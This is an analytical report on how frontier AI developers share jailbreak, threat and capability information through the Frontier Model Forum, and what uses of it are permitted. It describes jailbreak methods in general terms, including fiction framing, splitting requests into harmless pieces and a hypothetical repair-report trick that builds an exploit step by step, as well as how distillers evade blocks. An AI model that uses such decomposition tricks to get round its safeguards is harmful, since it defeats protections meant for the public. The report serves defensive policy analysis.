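# Permitted uses of safety information shared among frontier AI developers

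## What frontier AI developers share, and under which agreement

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Although they compete for the same customers, they share information about attacks on their models, the people behind those attacks, and dangerous capabilities discovered in new models. They do this mainly through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit they fund, under an agreement its member companies signed in March 2025. A company that receives information under the agreement may use it only for safety and security purposes. The FMF published a list of nine such purposes in May 2026.

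### Why competitors warn each other

Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making a nerve agent. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to answer anyway. The user might present the request as a scene in a novel, or spread it over a dozen harmless-looking questions. Because the large developers train on much the same text and teach refusal in similar ways, a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on a competitor's with little or no change. The developer that finds it first can fix only its own model, and the others stay vulnerable until their developers find it too or someone tells them.

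The FMF was passing on such findings before the agreement existed. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reports that the FMF helped notify researchers at other firms about several jailbreaks Anthropic had published and threat intelligence reports OpenAI had published. This is decent evidence that developers expect attacks on one company's models to work on others', but the FMF's public accounts of the agreement give no figure for how often they do.

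Cybersecurity companies have long shared data on attackers for the same reason. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* drew that parallel in April 2026, when it reported that the three companies were using the FMF to detect adversarial distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another company's model, at scale and against that company's terms. OpenAI confirmed its part; Google, Anthropic and the FMF declined to comment. The companies have a safety argument for doing this, since a copied model may lack the original's safeguards, and also a commercial one. US officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars in profit a year, according to one unnamed source in the report. Sharing a tip about a suspicious group of accounts can therefore protect both the public and the three companies'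 prices.

A company that shares a jailbreak also shows its rivals where its own model is weak. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the issue brief that contains the nine purposes, warns that sharing quickly loses its value once participants fear a regulator's penalty, a lawsuit or a competitive disadvantage. A use limit, meaning a rule on what a recipient may do with information, mainly addresses the fear of competitive disadvantage.

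### The Frontier Model Forum and its members

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), the FMF's executive director named the same six companies to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on 4 June 2026. As of 10 September 2026, *Publications*, the FMF's list of its public documents, included no announcement of another member.

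In *Our mission*, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) says its tasks are to identify best practices, advance the science of AI safety and security, and help government, academia, civil society and industry share information. It is a 501(c)(6) organisation under American tax law, as trade associations usually are, but it has a policy against lobbying. Member firms fund it through fees and a board of their representatives oversees it, so the FMF answers to the same companies that the use limits bind.

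A 2024 version of the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires a company that wants to join to show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, that it has a record of taking safety seriously, and that it will contribute to the Forum's work. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, on ordinary benchmarks or on tests of dangerous capabilities. A model can therefore meet this definition without being the best one available.

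### How the March 2025 agreement came about

The founders of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) gave it a mandate to set up trusted and secure ways of sharing safety information among companies, governments and other interested parties. *Our purpose*, its 2023 launch text, left the charter, governance and funding to be settled in the following months. The FMF announced the agreement on 28 March 2025, twenty months after the launch. For the last year of that period, it worked with the member firms' technical experts and lawyers on the scope of what the firms could exchange and the legal protections they needed. The lawyers were involved because competition law restricts what rivals may tell each other.

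The resulting agreement is much narrower than the mandate. Governments and civil society are not parties. Meserole calls the agreement a voluntary "side agreement", which suggests a contract separate from membership, though all six members have signed it. Sharing under the agreement also appears to be voluntary. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) published on 16 February 2026, describes an agreement that "enables signatories to share". None of the FMF's public accounts of the agreement mentions a duty to contribute, so a member could apparently sign, receive what the others send and offer little in return.

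### The three categories of covered information

Members may share "covered information" under the agreement, which must fall into one of three categories. The FMF reserves the channel for issues specific to frontier AI, so a flaw in a company's payroll software belongs in older cybersecurity channels, such as the information sharing and analysis centres where firms in one industry warn each other of attacks.

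Vulnerabilities are weaknesses that may compromise the safety, security or intended functioning of a frontier model. Examples include a jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to culture a dangerous virus, and data poisoning, where an attacker plants material in the text a developer will train on. In the February 2026 update, the FMF describes sharing "information and artifacts" and mentions repositories of jailbreaks. Members therefore exchange both descriptions of attacks and working attacks, which recipients can run, adapt or train on.

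Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a frontier model or to manipulate it. One developer might notice that forty accounts with the same payment pattern keep sending jailbreaks, and share the pattern so that others can look for it. Security staff call such a trace an indicator of compromise. This category covers threats to models, so it excludes much of what people do to third parties with a model's help. Some cases are hard to classify. Meserole told the subcommittee about fairly unskilled criminals who develop and sell AI-generated ransomware, and whether such a person has "manipulated" the model may depend on whether it first refused. Adversarial distillation is also hard to classify, because the published definitions do not mention it. It is a threat under those definitions only if breaking the terms of service counts as unauthorised access or manipulation.

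Capabilities of concern are abilities of frontier models that could cause large-scale harm. The FMF's examples are abilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyberattacks, and model autonomy (the capacity to act without human direction). If a developer found in testing that its new model could break into widely used server software without human guidance, other developers would want to know, because their own next models may soon be able to do the same. Safety and commercial information are probably hardest to separate in this category, because a rival that learns what an unreleased model can do also learns something about the product.

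### Content, recipients and use

The categories determine what a member may share, but not who may receive it or what the recipient may do with it. In the virus jailbreak example, the company that found the jailbreak may share it because it is a vulnerability in a frontier model, but the release date of that company's next product falls into no category. The other five members may receive the jailbreak, but a university laboratory may not. A recipient may test its own model with the jailbreak and strengthen a filter against it. It may not use the jailbreak to make the contributor look bad in a sales pitch, because the nine covered uses (the purposes for which recipients may use covered information) all serve safety and security.

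A company can follow one of these rules while breaking another. If an engineer gives the jailbreak to an outside academic purely for safety research, the purpose is proper but the recipient appears not to be. This is onward sharing, which means passing received information to someone outside the original exchange. If a colleague gives the same jailbreak to the marketing department, the colleague has kept it inside the company but still misused it.

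The meaning of "inside the company" is unclear, because no public source specifies which parts of a member count as the recipient. The FMF's May 2026 brief lists Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as a member, while Meserole's testimony lists Google. The difference could matter a great deal for a firm with cloud, advertising and security businesses. The public accounts also don't address outside contractors.

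### Sharing is not incident reporting

Companies also tell governments about things that go wrong. Incident reporting, as the Frontier Model Forum defines it, is a formal notification to a public authority that a serious safety or security incident has occurred. Usually a law, a regulation or an order compels it, though companies can report voluntarily too. A specific event sets it off, the information flows one way, and the purpose is oversight. Members of the FMF share continuously and in all directions, and they do so to prevent the next attack. (Incident response is something else again: the work of containing an incident and recovering from it.)

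If a gang tries a new jailbreak and a filter stops it, the developer may not have to report the near miss to any authority, but other developers would still want to see the jailbreak. The FMF argues that developers should share such lesser events through voluntary channels. If the jailbreak had led to a real attack, the developer might have had to notify an authority, and could still have warned the other FMF members.

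In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) stated in slides for a workshop by NIST, the US standards agency, that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. It also advises against requiring companies to report incidents because they take part in a sharing forum, arguing that they would then share less. The argument is plausible, but it is also convenient for the FMF's members, whose private exchanges would stay hidden from regulators unless the members chose to disclose them.

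Some developers voluntarily share information with the US government. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, those three companies agreed in May 2026 to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of NIST, access to models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated similar earlier agreements. The five companies include xAI, which is not an FMF member, and exclude FMF members Amazon and Meta.

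### Companies outside the agreement

When the FMF announced the agreement, it restricted sharing to its members "at this stage". In the February 2026 update, it said it intended to pilot voluntary sharing with outsiders, beginning with other frontier AI companies, but it named no company and gave no date. In the May brief, it was still "working to expand" the arrangement. The brief also says that the FMF has "piloted" sharing, referring to the six existing members rather than outsiders.

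No public document shows that the pilot with outsiders has begun. The FMF's list of publications contained no such announcement as of 10 September 2026, but the pilot may have started unannounced because the channel is confidential. An outside company would receive the same sensitive material as members without a seat on the board that oversees the FMF. Limits on its use of that material would have to depend more on the wording of the contract and less on the familiarity that members have with one another.

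Two newer groups include some FMF members but are separate from the FMF, and neither operates under the March 2025 agreement. The Open Secure AI Alliance, which the chipmaker Nvidia announced in July 2026 and the Linux Foundation now runs, develops and shares tools for AI safety and cyber defence. Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reports that the alliance's website lists more than 100 companies, including Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, but not Google, Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body, which they hope to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

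### What is public

Public sources include the March 2025 announcement, the February 2026 progress update, the May 2026 issue brief and the Frontier Model Forum's web page *FMF Information Sharing*. In June 2026, that page still defined the three categories in the words of the original announcement. Meserole's testimony and the workshop slides add a few details. The agreement itself is not on the FMF's list of publications. Outsiders know the nine covered uses only from a table in the issue brief, which gives each a name and a one-sentence description. They cannot check how closely these descriptions follow the contract that the six companies signed.

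## The nine permitted uses and the wording of their limits

The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief of 12 May 2026 lists the nine covered uses in a table headed "Scope of Covered Use". When the Forum announced the agreement in March 2025, it described the three categories of information members could share but not how recipients could use it. Outsiders did not know the permitted uses until the brief appeared more than a year later.

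The version below paraphrases the nine descriptions and quotes only the words that set a limit.

| Covered use | What the recipient may do | Limiting words |
|---|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve the detection of threats; build up intelligence on attackers, such as indicators of compromise and profiles | "solely for safety and security purposes" |
| Safe development of models | Shape how it develops models, for example by writing synthetic data for fine-tuning | "safety-specific"; "to address known safety gaps" |
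| Incident response | Prepare procedures and countermeasures for particular threats | "in advance"; "limited to safety and security incidents" |
| Model evaluations | Design tests of models, including automated benchmarks and red-teaming | "limited to identifying and mitigating safety- and security-relevant risks" |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defences, for example against adversarial inputs or poisoned training data | "known attack methods"; "for safety and security purposes only" |
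| Safety research | Advance research on AI safety and make independent evaluations possible | "to promote responsible development" |
| Safety guidance development | Write in-house rules, decide who oversees them and set out how staff comply | "directly related to AI safety and security" |
| Monitoring and detection systems | Improve systems that spot odd behaviour, unauthorised access or possible misuse | "for safety and security purposes only" |
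| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix weaknesses | "an organization's own systems"; "limited to safety- and security-relevant assessments" |

### How the limits differ

Six of the nine rows explicitly restrict the use with "solely", "only" or "limited to". The rows for safe development, safety research and safety guidance have no such wording and are limited only by subject: the development practice must be specific to safety, the research must be safety research, and the policy must relate directly to safety and security.

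The difference matters when a company has two reasons for doing something. Suppose a recipient rewrites its policy on which employees may use a model without filters, partly because of a shared jailbreak and partly because a large customer wants to see such a policy before signing a contract. The guidance row covers this whatever the motive, because the policy relates directly to AI safety. Now suppose the company upgrades its monitoring system for the same two reasons. Read literally, the monitoring row forbids this, because it allows such work "for safety and security purposes only" and winning a customer is not a safety purpose. The lawyers of six companies are unlikely to have intended this difference. The table probably compresses longer clauses, and the contract itself is probably more uniform.

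The exclusive words also restrict different things. In the rows on threat detection, safeguards and monitoring, they restrict the company's purpose. In the rows on incident response and vulnerability assessments, they restrict the kind of incident or assessment. A company can apply a restriction on kind without asking about anyone's motives. For example, a plan for handling billing errors isn't a plan for a safety or security incident. Purpose is harder to establish because it depends on what people intended. The limit on model evaluations falls somewhere between the two. Tests must be aimed at finding and reducing risks, so a company can't use shared prompts to measure a model's general programming ability.

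Vulnerability assessment is the only permitted use with a limit on where it can be done. The recipient may look for weaknesses only in its "own systems". The FMF doesn't say whether this includes another developer's model that the recipient hosts in its cloud, or a customer's product built on the recipient's model.

Some of the wording causes problems if read strictly. Safe development mentions "known safety gaps" and safeguards mentions "known attack methods", so a company could train against the jailbreak it received but not against the variation that attackers will probably try next. That would make little sense, and the research row probably covers predicting such variations anyway. The incident response row covers countermeasures that a company identifies "in advance", although the same brief defines incident response as real-time work under pressure. A company in the middle of an attack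 would therefore have to rely on the safeguards or monitoring row.

The safety research row covers independent "capability and safety evaluations", where "capability" could have two meanings. In ordinary usage, a capability evaluation measures how well a model writes code or solves mathematics problems. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* uses the term more narrowly, for procedures that determine whether a model has abilities that could increase risks to public safety and security, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon. The narrower meaning is probably the one intended in the research row, because otherwise a company could do general performance testing as research even though the evaluations row excludes it.

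### Uses that fit two rows

Threat detection and monitoring overlap almost completely. Both are limited to safety and security purposes, so it makes no difference which one a company relies on. Overlap becomes a problem when two uses have different limits.

Fine-tuning is the most common case in which two permitted uses overlap. Training a model to refuse a shared jailbreak is part of developing it safely, and the safe development row mentions fine-tuning. The same training also improves a defence against a known attack, which the safeguards row allows for safety and security purposes "only". The FMF has published no rule for deciding which limit applies.

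The recipient's lawyer would argue that one fitting row is enough. The Frontier Model Forum permits use "only within defined categories", and that wording does not require a use to satisfy every category it touches. But on this reading the exclusive words restrict very little, because a company can describe most technical work as development or research. The contributor's lawyer would reply that "only" is meant to stop the recipient from avoiding a limit by relabelling the work, so the recipient must respect the limit of every row that fits. A possible compromise is the common rule of interpretation that the more specific provision prevails. Fine-tuning would then fall under safe development, because that row mentions the technique.

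The first reading fits the published wording best, while the second fits the apparent aim. The brief describes all nine categories as "explicitly oriented toward making frontier AI more safe and secure", which suggests that every use must serve safety, but not that safety must be its only purpose.

A second overlap arises when a company receives a jailbreak and wants to test it on a third company's public model, perhaps to warn that company. The vulnerability row excludes this test because the model isn't the recipient's own. The evaluations row has no such restriction, and red-teaming a competitor's model can also identify a safety risk. The test is allowed if satisfying one relevant row is enough, but forbidden if it must satisfy every relevant row.

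OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a legally binding agreement in September 2026 to test each other's models, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models*. Each would get access to the other's commercial models and would agree not to keep the data from the tests. The FMF's nine permitted uses instead limit what shared information can be used for. That the two companies wanted a separate contract is only slight evidence that they don't think the FMF agreement already covers such tests, because they would need terms for access to the models anyway.

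### What a closed list leaves out

The nine categories form a closed list, so recipients may not use the information for anything else. The members could instead have prohibited a few uses, such as advertising, and allowed everything else. A closed list is safer for contributors because they don't have to foresee every way a rival might profit from their information. But it also forbids useful things nobody thought of. For instance, a lawsuit against the gang behind an attack would serve security, but none of the nine descriptions mentions legal action.

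The list of categories is exhaustive, but the examples that four of the descriptions introduce with "such as" or "including" are only illustrations. For example, a company may build a defence against a known attack of a kind that the safeguards row doesn't mention, provided that the defence serves safety or security.

The FMF has published no list of forbidden uses. What falls outside the nine rows is therefore an inference from a published summary, and the contract may contain definitions or exceptions that change it. With that caution, four kinds of use seem to be out:

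- **General capability gains.** No row covers making a model better at ordinary work. Safe development comes closest, but the practice has to be "safety-specific".
- **Marketing.** A company may learn from a shared record that its own model is the more robust one. No row lets it use the record to win customers.
- **Pricing.** A description of a defence might reveal how much extra computing a competitor spends on filtering each request. The recipient may copy the defence, but it may not use the cost estimate to set its own prices.
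- **Product planning.** If one developer warns that its unreleased model can break into server software, the others may test their own next models for the same ability. They may not rearrange their launch dates to get ahead of the product.

Delaying a launch is more complicated than bringing one forward. If a company's own tests confirm the danger and it holds its model back until the safeguards work, the decision fits safe development reasonably well. If two companies agree that both will wait, they are making a deal about output rather than using information, and none of the nine rows covers such a deal. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a 2026 analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a joint commitment to slow development can look like an agreement between competitors to restrict output or innovation.

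Confidentiality contracts usually exempt information that the recipient already had or later finds independently. The published table contains no such exemption, but it would be odd if the agreement had none. A company whose testers found a jailbreak in March would be unlikely to accept limits on using it just because a competitor sent the same jailbreak in April.

The Frontier Model Forum's (FMF's) *Progress Update* from February 2026 describes how the FMF used the agreement to develop practice documents and evaluation datasets about dual-use prompts, which are requests that can serve a legitimate or a harmful end depending on who makes them. The datasets fit the evaluations row, but the practice documents fit the guidance row less well, because that row covers "internal" policies and these documents are for several companies. Either the members read the rows on research and evaluation broadly,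 or the contract gives the FMF a separate permission that the table omits. The second explanation seems more likely, because the FMF also plans to distribute material to the wider field that is too sensitive to publish.

### One jailbreak and ten proposed uses

A hypothetical example shows how the list works. Company A discovers a jailbreak family, a group of prompts that rely on the same trick. The trick is to give the model a half-finished repair report for a piece of software and ask it to fill in the gaps one at a time. Each answer looks harmless, but together the answers form a working program for breaking into that software.

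Company A sends Company B a record with a description of the trick, 200 working prompts, and a payment pattern common to the accounts that used them. Company A adds a note that its unreleased model writes the complete attack program, but its released model gets stuck halfway. The record therefore covers a vulnerability, a threat and a capability of concern.

Company A also rates the severity using the FMF's draft Jailbreak Rating Framework, which Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes. The framework has four scores from zero to three: how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Company A gives this family three points for ease of use, because a beginner can run it with little effort. According to Business Standard's *Explained*, the ratings should help organisations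 decide what to fix first, so Company B can treat that score as a reason to hurry. It shouldn't rely on the score too heavily, because the FMF is taking comments on the first version until 21 December 2026 and, as Tom's Hardware reports, advises against relying on it before then.

The verdicts below come from applying the published wording to ten things Company B might do with the record. The FMF has not ruled on any of them.

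| Company B's proposed use | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Run the 200 prompts against its own model before release | Allowed | Model evaluations and vulnerability assessments both cover it |
| 2. Write thousands of variations and fine-tune its model to refuse them | Allowed | Safe development mentions synthetic data for this purpose |
| 3. Search its own logs for the payment pattern | Allowed | Threat detection and monitoring both cover it |
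| 4. Run the prompts against Company C's public model | Doubtful | The evaluations row may allow it, but the vulnerability row stops at Company B's own systems |
| 5. Give the prompts to an independent testing organisation | Doubtful | The purpose fits safety research, but the testing organisation isn't a member |
| 6. Send the record to a government agency | Doubtful | No row mentions disclosure to authorities, though a legal duty might override the contract |
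| 7. Retrain its filter on the prompts, then relax it so that it blocks fewer harmless requests | Doubtful | Both safety and the product may gain |
| 8. Train its coding model on the repair-report format because the format draws out better code | Excluded | This is a general capability gain |
| 9. Show customers a chart in which its model resists the prompts better than Company A's | Excluded | This is marketing |
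| 10. Launch its own coding product earlier because of the note on Company A's unreleased model | Excluded | This is product planning |

Uses 1 and 9 both start with Company B running the prompts on its model. Company B may do this and learn that its model resists them, but it may not then advertise the result. Each thing it does with the information must be permitted separately, even if the previous step was allowed. A borderline case would be a line in the safety documentation for Company B's next model reporting that the model refuses a new family of jailbreaks, without mentioning Company A. It is not public whether the limits extend to results that a company derives from shared information.

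The fifth use depends on what "independent" means in the safety research row. It could mean testers outside the recipient, since a clause about enabling independent evaluations would have little point if outsiders could never see any shared information. The contract may therefore let a contributor approve an outside tester. "Independent" could also mean a team inside the recipient that works separately from the model's developers, in which case the clause gives outsiders no access.

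Company A would probably fear the sixth use most. The guidance row covers "compliance procedures", but writing a procedure for reports to the government is different from filing one, and the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) stays out of mandatory incident reporting. A jailbreak can have serious consequences for a developer once officials know about it. According to *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, in the newsletter Resilient Cyber, a jailbreak triggered export controls on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 in 2026, after researchers at Amazon had allegedly found a way past its safeguards. Amazon and Anthropic are both FMF members. The case explains why a company might hesitate to send a competitor 200 working prompts without knowing whether an agency could receive them next. It is not evidence that anyone misused shared information, since Amazon's researchers could have found the method themselves.

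### When a safety fix also improves the product

The seventh use, retraining the filter, is the hardest. Anthropic describes the filters on Claude Fable 5, called classifiers, as AI systems that run alongside the model to detect and block dangerous uses. When a classifier can't tell whether a request is harmful, a cautious developer blocks it. SecurityBrief UK reports that Fable 5 has a wider "safety margin" than earlier models, so its classifiers block some harmless requests. Paying customers want help with harmless work in this area, such as debugging, patching and security training. A classifier that better distinguishes attacks from ordinary work can make a model both safer and more useful.

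Some invented numbers make the problem clearer. Before the record arrives, Company B's filter stops 80 of every 100 attacks from this jailbreak family and wrongly blocks 8 of every 100 harmless programming requests. Company B retrains the filter on the shared prompts and can then choose how strict to make it:

| Setting | Attacks stopped, of 100 | Harmless requests blocked, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
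| Old filter | 80 | 8 |
| New filter, strict | 98 | 8 |
| New filter, middle | 95 | 4 |
| New filter, lenient | 80 | 1 |

With the strict setting, the whole improvement goes into safety, which the safeguards row plainly allows. With the lenient setting, Company B stops no more attacks than before and has used Company A's warning to make its product more convenient, which is hard to reconcile with "for safety and security purposes only". Company B could answer that the lenient setting helps defenders, because many of the unblocked requests come from people who repair software. This argument has some merit, but it would also justify nearly any improvement to a coding model, since nearly any improvement helps somebody who works in security.

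The middle setting is the realistic one. It makes more sense to read "only" as requiring that Company B would have done the same work with the same information even without commercial gain. "Only" can't rule out all commercial gain, because customers prefer a safer model, so every covered use would break the limit. The retraining passes this test. Choosing the middle setting over the strict one doesn't quite pass, since Company B accepted stopping three fewer attacks in every hundred so that its customers would meet fewer refusals. But it had to make the same trade-off with the old filter, and its users are much better protected than before. The middle setting is therefore probably allowed, though Company A could reasonably disagree, and only Company B knows why it chose that setting.

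The overlap between rows makes the question even harder. If retraining a filter counts as safe development, Company B doesn't have to satisfy the word "only". It could even argue that the lenient setting is permitted, because it retrained the filter to close a known safety gap and adjusted the strictness afterwards.

Members already face the mixed-purpose problem in practice. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information on adversarial distillation. This sharing serves both security and the companies' revenue, but the threat detection row allows such work "solely" for safety and security.

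If "solely" excluded every commercial motive, this exchange would break the limit, assuming it takes place under the March 2025 agreement. Evidently the companies either don't read the word that way or rely on some other arrangement. It is more workable to read "solely" as a limit on what the recipient does with the information. A company that uses a list of suspicious accounts to block copying is doing security work, even if it also protects its revenue, but one that uses the list to work out which customers its rival is losing is doing market research.

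## Using shared information to detect attackers and misuse

Two of the nine covered uses, threat detection and monitoring, let a recipient look for attackers among its own users. In practice, detection leads to monitoring. An analyst searches old logs for a pattern that another company reported, and if the analyst finds a match, engineers turn the pattern into an automatic alert.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one such investigation. In February 2026, the company accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its model Claude and train their own models on them. Anthropic competes with these companies. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety, Model Distillation And U.S.-China Talks*, the accused companies and Chinese officials dispute or reject the allegations.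 The account is still useful because it explains what evidence the investigators used.

### From a banned account to a competitor's logs

A developer learns very little from a single banned account. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning, which looks like an ordinary office request. It became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. The three campaigns together produced more than 16 million exchanges, or roughly 670 per account, which a busy programmer could reach through legitimate use. Usage differed between accounts, but the average explains why investigators look for links between them instead of waiting for one extremely heavy user.

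In DeepSeek's case, the links were shared payment methods, identical traffic patterns and coordinated timing. Investigators use such links to produce indicators, which a computer can search for, and an actor profile, which describes the people behind the accounts and how they behave. A profile can record behavior that a list of addresses would not reveal. For example, Anthropic reported that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Another developer that knew this would watch its traffic most closely in the days after a release.

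The recipient then searches its own sign-ups, payments and requests for matches. It can't simply ban every matching account, because most may be innocent. Suppose Company B has ten million accounts, of which 500 belong to an attacker reported by Company A. The shared payment pattern matches 450 of the 500, but it also matches one in every thousand innocent accounts, or about 10,000. Only about 4% of the matches belong to the attacker. Company B then checks the matched accounts for coordinated timing, which it finds in 80% of the attacker's accounts but only 1% of the innocent ones. That leaves 360 of the attacker's accounts and about 100 innocent ones.

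A reviewer must now check the remaining 460. The Frontier Model Forum suggests pairing automated monitoring with manual review, though it was writing about incident response. The reviewer might ban an account, ask for proof of identity, limit the number of requests, or leave the account open and watch it. Watching can reveal more about an operation. Anthropic could follow the MiniMax campaign from data collection to launch because it found the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. But the attacker keeps collecting data while the account stays open. A ban alerts the attacker, who may then drop a pattern that other companies are still using for detection.

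A recipient's findings can also help the contributor. Anthropic says that in some cases industry partners had seen the same actors and behaviour on their own platforms, which strengthened its conclusions about who was responsible. It says it is sharing technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities, but it doesn't name the recipients, publish the indicators or mention the FMF. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any of this sharing took place under the March 2025 agreement.

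### Which indicators work at another company

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has listed information that US companies could usefully share to counter distillation: account indicators, network origins, behavioural patterns and hashed prompts. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) cites the list. These indicators differ widely in how well they work outside the company that found them. The assessments below are inferences from how the indicators work and how attackers have behaved. Anthropic doesn't publish figures for how often each kind of indicator was accurate.

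| Indicator | Value to another company | How it expires or misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Account name or number | Low, unless the attacker reuses an email address or phone number | Attackers replace banned accounts with new ones |
| Network address | High, but often only briefly | Attackers and ordinary customers may share an address |
| Payment method | High while the attacker keeps using it | A reseller may pay for many unrelated customers |
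| Hashed prompt | High for exact copies | A small change in wording defeats it |
| Structure and timing of requests | High, and it lasts longer | Legitimate businesses also send repetitive, automated requests |
| Details that match a named person | Useful for working out who is responsible | Someone can borrow or fake an identity |

A hash is a short code computed from a text. Two companies that apply the same method to the same prompt get the same code, so Company B can check whether it received a prompt without Company A revealing the text. This works well for a jailbreak that people copy from a forum but badly for detecting distillation, because changing even one comma produces a different code and the campaigns Anthropic describes used many variations of a prompt.

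Network addresses have a different weakness, which is that attackers can share them with unrelated customers. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, so the accused developers reached it through proxy services, which resell access from elsewhere. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers, so a company that blocks the network's addresses will block those customers too.

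Attackers can also change routes quickly. The NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory of September 2026, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...*, reports that Chinese distillers use automated systems to switch requests to another route when a developer blocks one. Some intermediaries also automatically obscure the information that identifies users. A shared address may therefore stop being useful as soon as the first recipient acts on it. Behaviour is harder to change, because a distiller needs large numbers of similar requests to get useful training data.

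The agencies also say that the companies spread their operations over several providers so that no single provider sees the whole operation. This is the best practical reason for sharing indicators. Three developers might each see a few hundred unremarkable accounts and recognise a campaign only when they compare payment methods.

Some attacks leave a better indicator outside the developer's logs. Meserole told Congress about malware that Google described in November 2025, the first known to call general-purpose AI models while running to have them write malicious functions on demand. Anyone with a copy can study the requests it sends, and developers could then search for those requests even if the accounts behind them looked normal. Meserole doesn't say what Google passed to other developers. For OpenAI's threat reports, the FMF has said that it helped notify researchers at other firms,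 but not which indicators they received.

### Limits on what a profile can be used for

An actor profile can be useful to a company's product team as well as its security team. Anthropic knew which abilities MiniMax was trying to copy before MiniMax released its model, and it compared the timing of the campaign with MiniMax's public product roadmap. Another developer that received this information could strengthen its defences around the same abilities, but it could not use the information to adjust its product plans to compete with MiniMax. The agreement limits recipients to safety and security uses, even when the information is about a company outside the agreement, such as MiniMax.

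The monitoring use is broader than the category of threats, which covers only attacks on models, because it lets recipients improve systems that detect "potential misuse". A recipient could therefore use a pattern from an attack on a model to find a user writing fraudulent emails to pensioners. That seems to be allowed, because stopping fraud is a safety purpose.

#### Personal data

Attacker profiles often contain information about identifiable people. Anthropic traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, and it linked the Moonshot campaign to senior employees by comparing request data with their public profiles. It did not publish their names. Whether a developer may send such names to a competitor depends on data-protection law as well as the FMF agreement.

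Under the purpose limitation rule in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not later use it in a way that is incompatible with them. Suppose Company A collected a customer's card details to charge for a subscription and now wants to send them to Company B as an indicator. Company A has to consider how closely the two purposes are related, the kind of data involved, the possible consequences for the customer, and how the data will be protected. The GDPR's preamble recognises network and information security as a legitimate interest, but only for processing that is strictly necessary and proportionate. Sharing a hashed card number is easier to justify than sharing a name, which is easier to justify than sharing a full record of someone's conversations. Hashed data may still be covered by the GDPR,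 because a company that holds the same card number can work out whose it is.

A contributor can permit a recipient to go beyond the FMF's contractual use limit, but it can't waive the GDPR rights of the person in the profile. A covered use can therefore still be unlawful. For example, Company B might keep a suspect's name for ten years in case it becomes useful. The purpose would be security, but the GDPR forbids keeping personal data longer than the purpose requires.

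The GDPR protects only some of the people in such a profile. It covers data processing by a company's European operations, and by outside companies that offer services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. A researcher in Beijing who uses a fraudulent American account may have no claim under it, but an ordinary customer in Lyon who bought access from the same proxy service, and whose data may well be in the same profile, probably does.

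#### Users whom several companies flag by mistake

Sharing can also spread a mistake. For example, a graduate student who studies jailbreaks might connect through a network that a proxy service also uses. Company A mistakenly bans her and shares the indicators, and Companies B and C find matches and ban her the same afternoon. If only Company A had banned her, she could have switched to a competitor. Instead, she may lose access to most of the best models at once, and a company could also close her email or cloud account.

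Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because attackers most often exploited those routes to set up fraudulent accounts. Honest students, security researchers and small companies are therefore more likely than most customers to be mistaken for attackers.

The companies may also mistake repetition for confirmation. If Company B bans the student solely because of Company A's report and then tells Company A about the ban, it may look as if two companies independently found her suspicious, when there is still only one piece of evidence. Company B could avoid this by treating the report as a reason to investigate, banning her only on evidence from its own logs, and telling Company A which evidence is new.

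Appeals are difficult too, since Company B may not be free to tell her that a competitor's confidential report started the investigation. The Frontier Model Forum says it has protocols for confidential exchange, but it has not publicly described a procedure for withdrawing a mistaken indicator or a way for a user to challenge one. The GDPR offers some protection by restricting decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone, which could include closing an account that a person needs for work. Having a human reviewer who merely approves every match would be unlikely to satisfy that rule.

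### Adversarial distillation as the boundary case

The hardest question about these two uses is whether they cover adversarial distillation, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are using the FMF to detect. According to the April 2026 Hindustan Times report, the three companies also want to identify and stop those responsible, but they were still sharing only limited information because they were unsure what antitrust guidance allowed.

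Anthropic's figures from February give an idea of what there is to detect:

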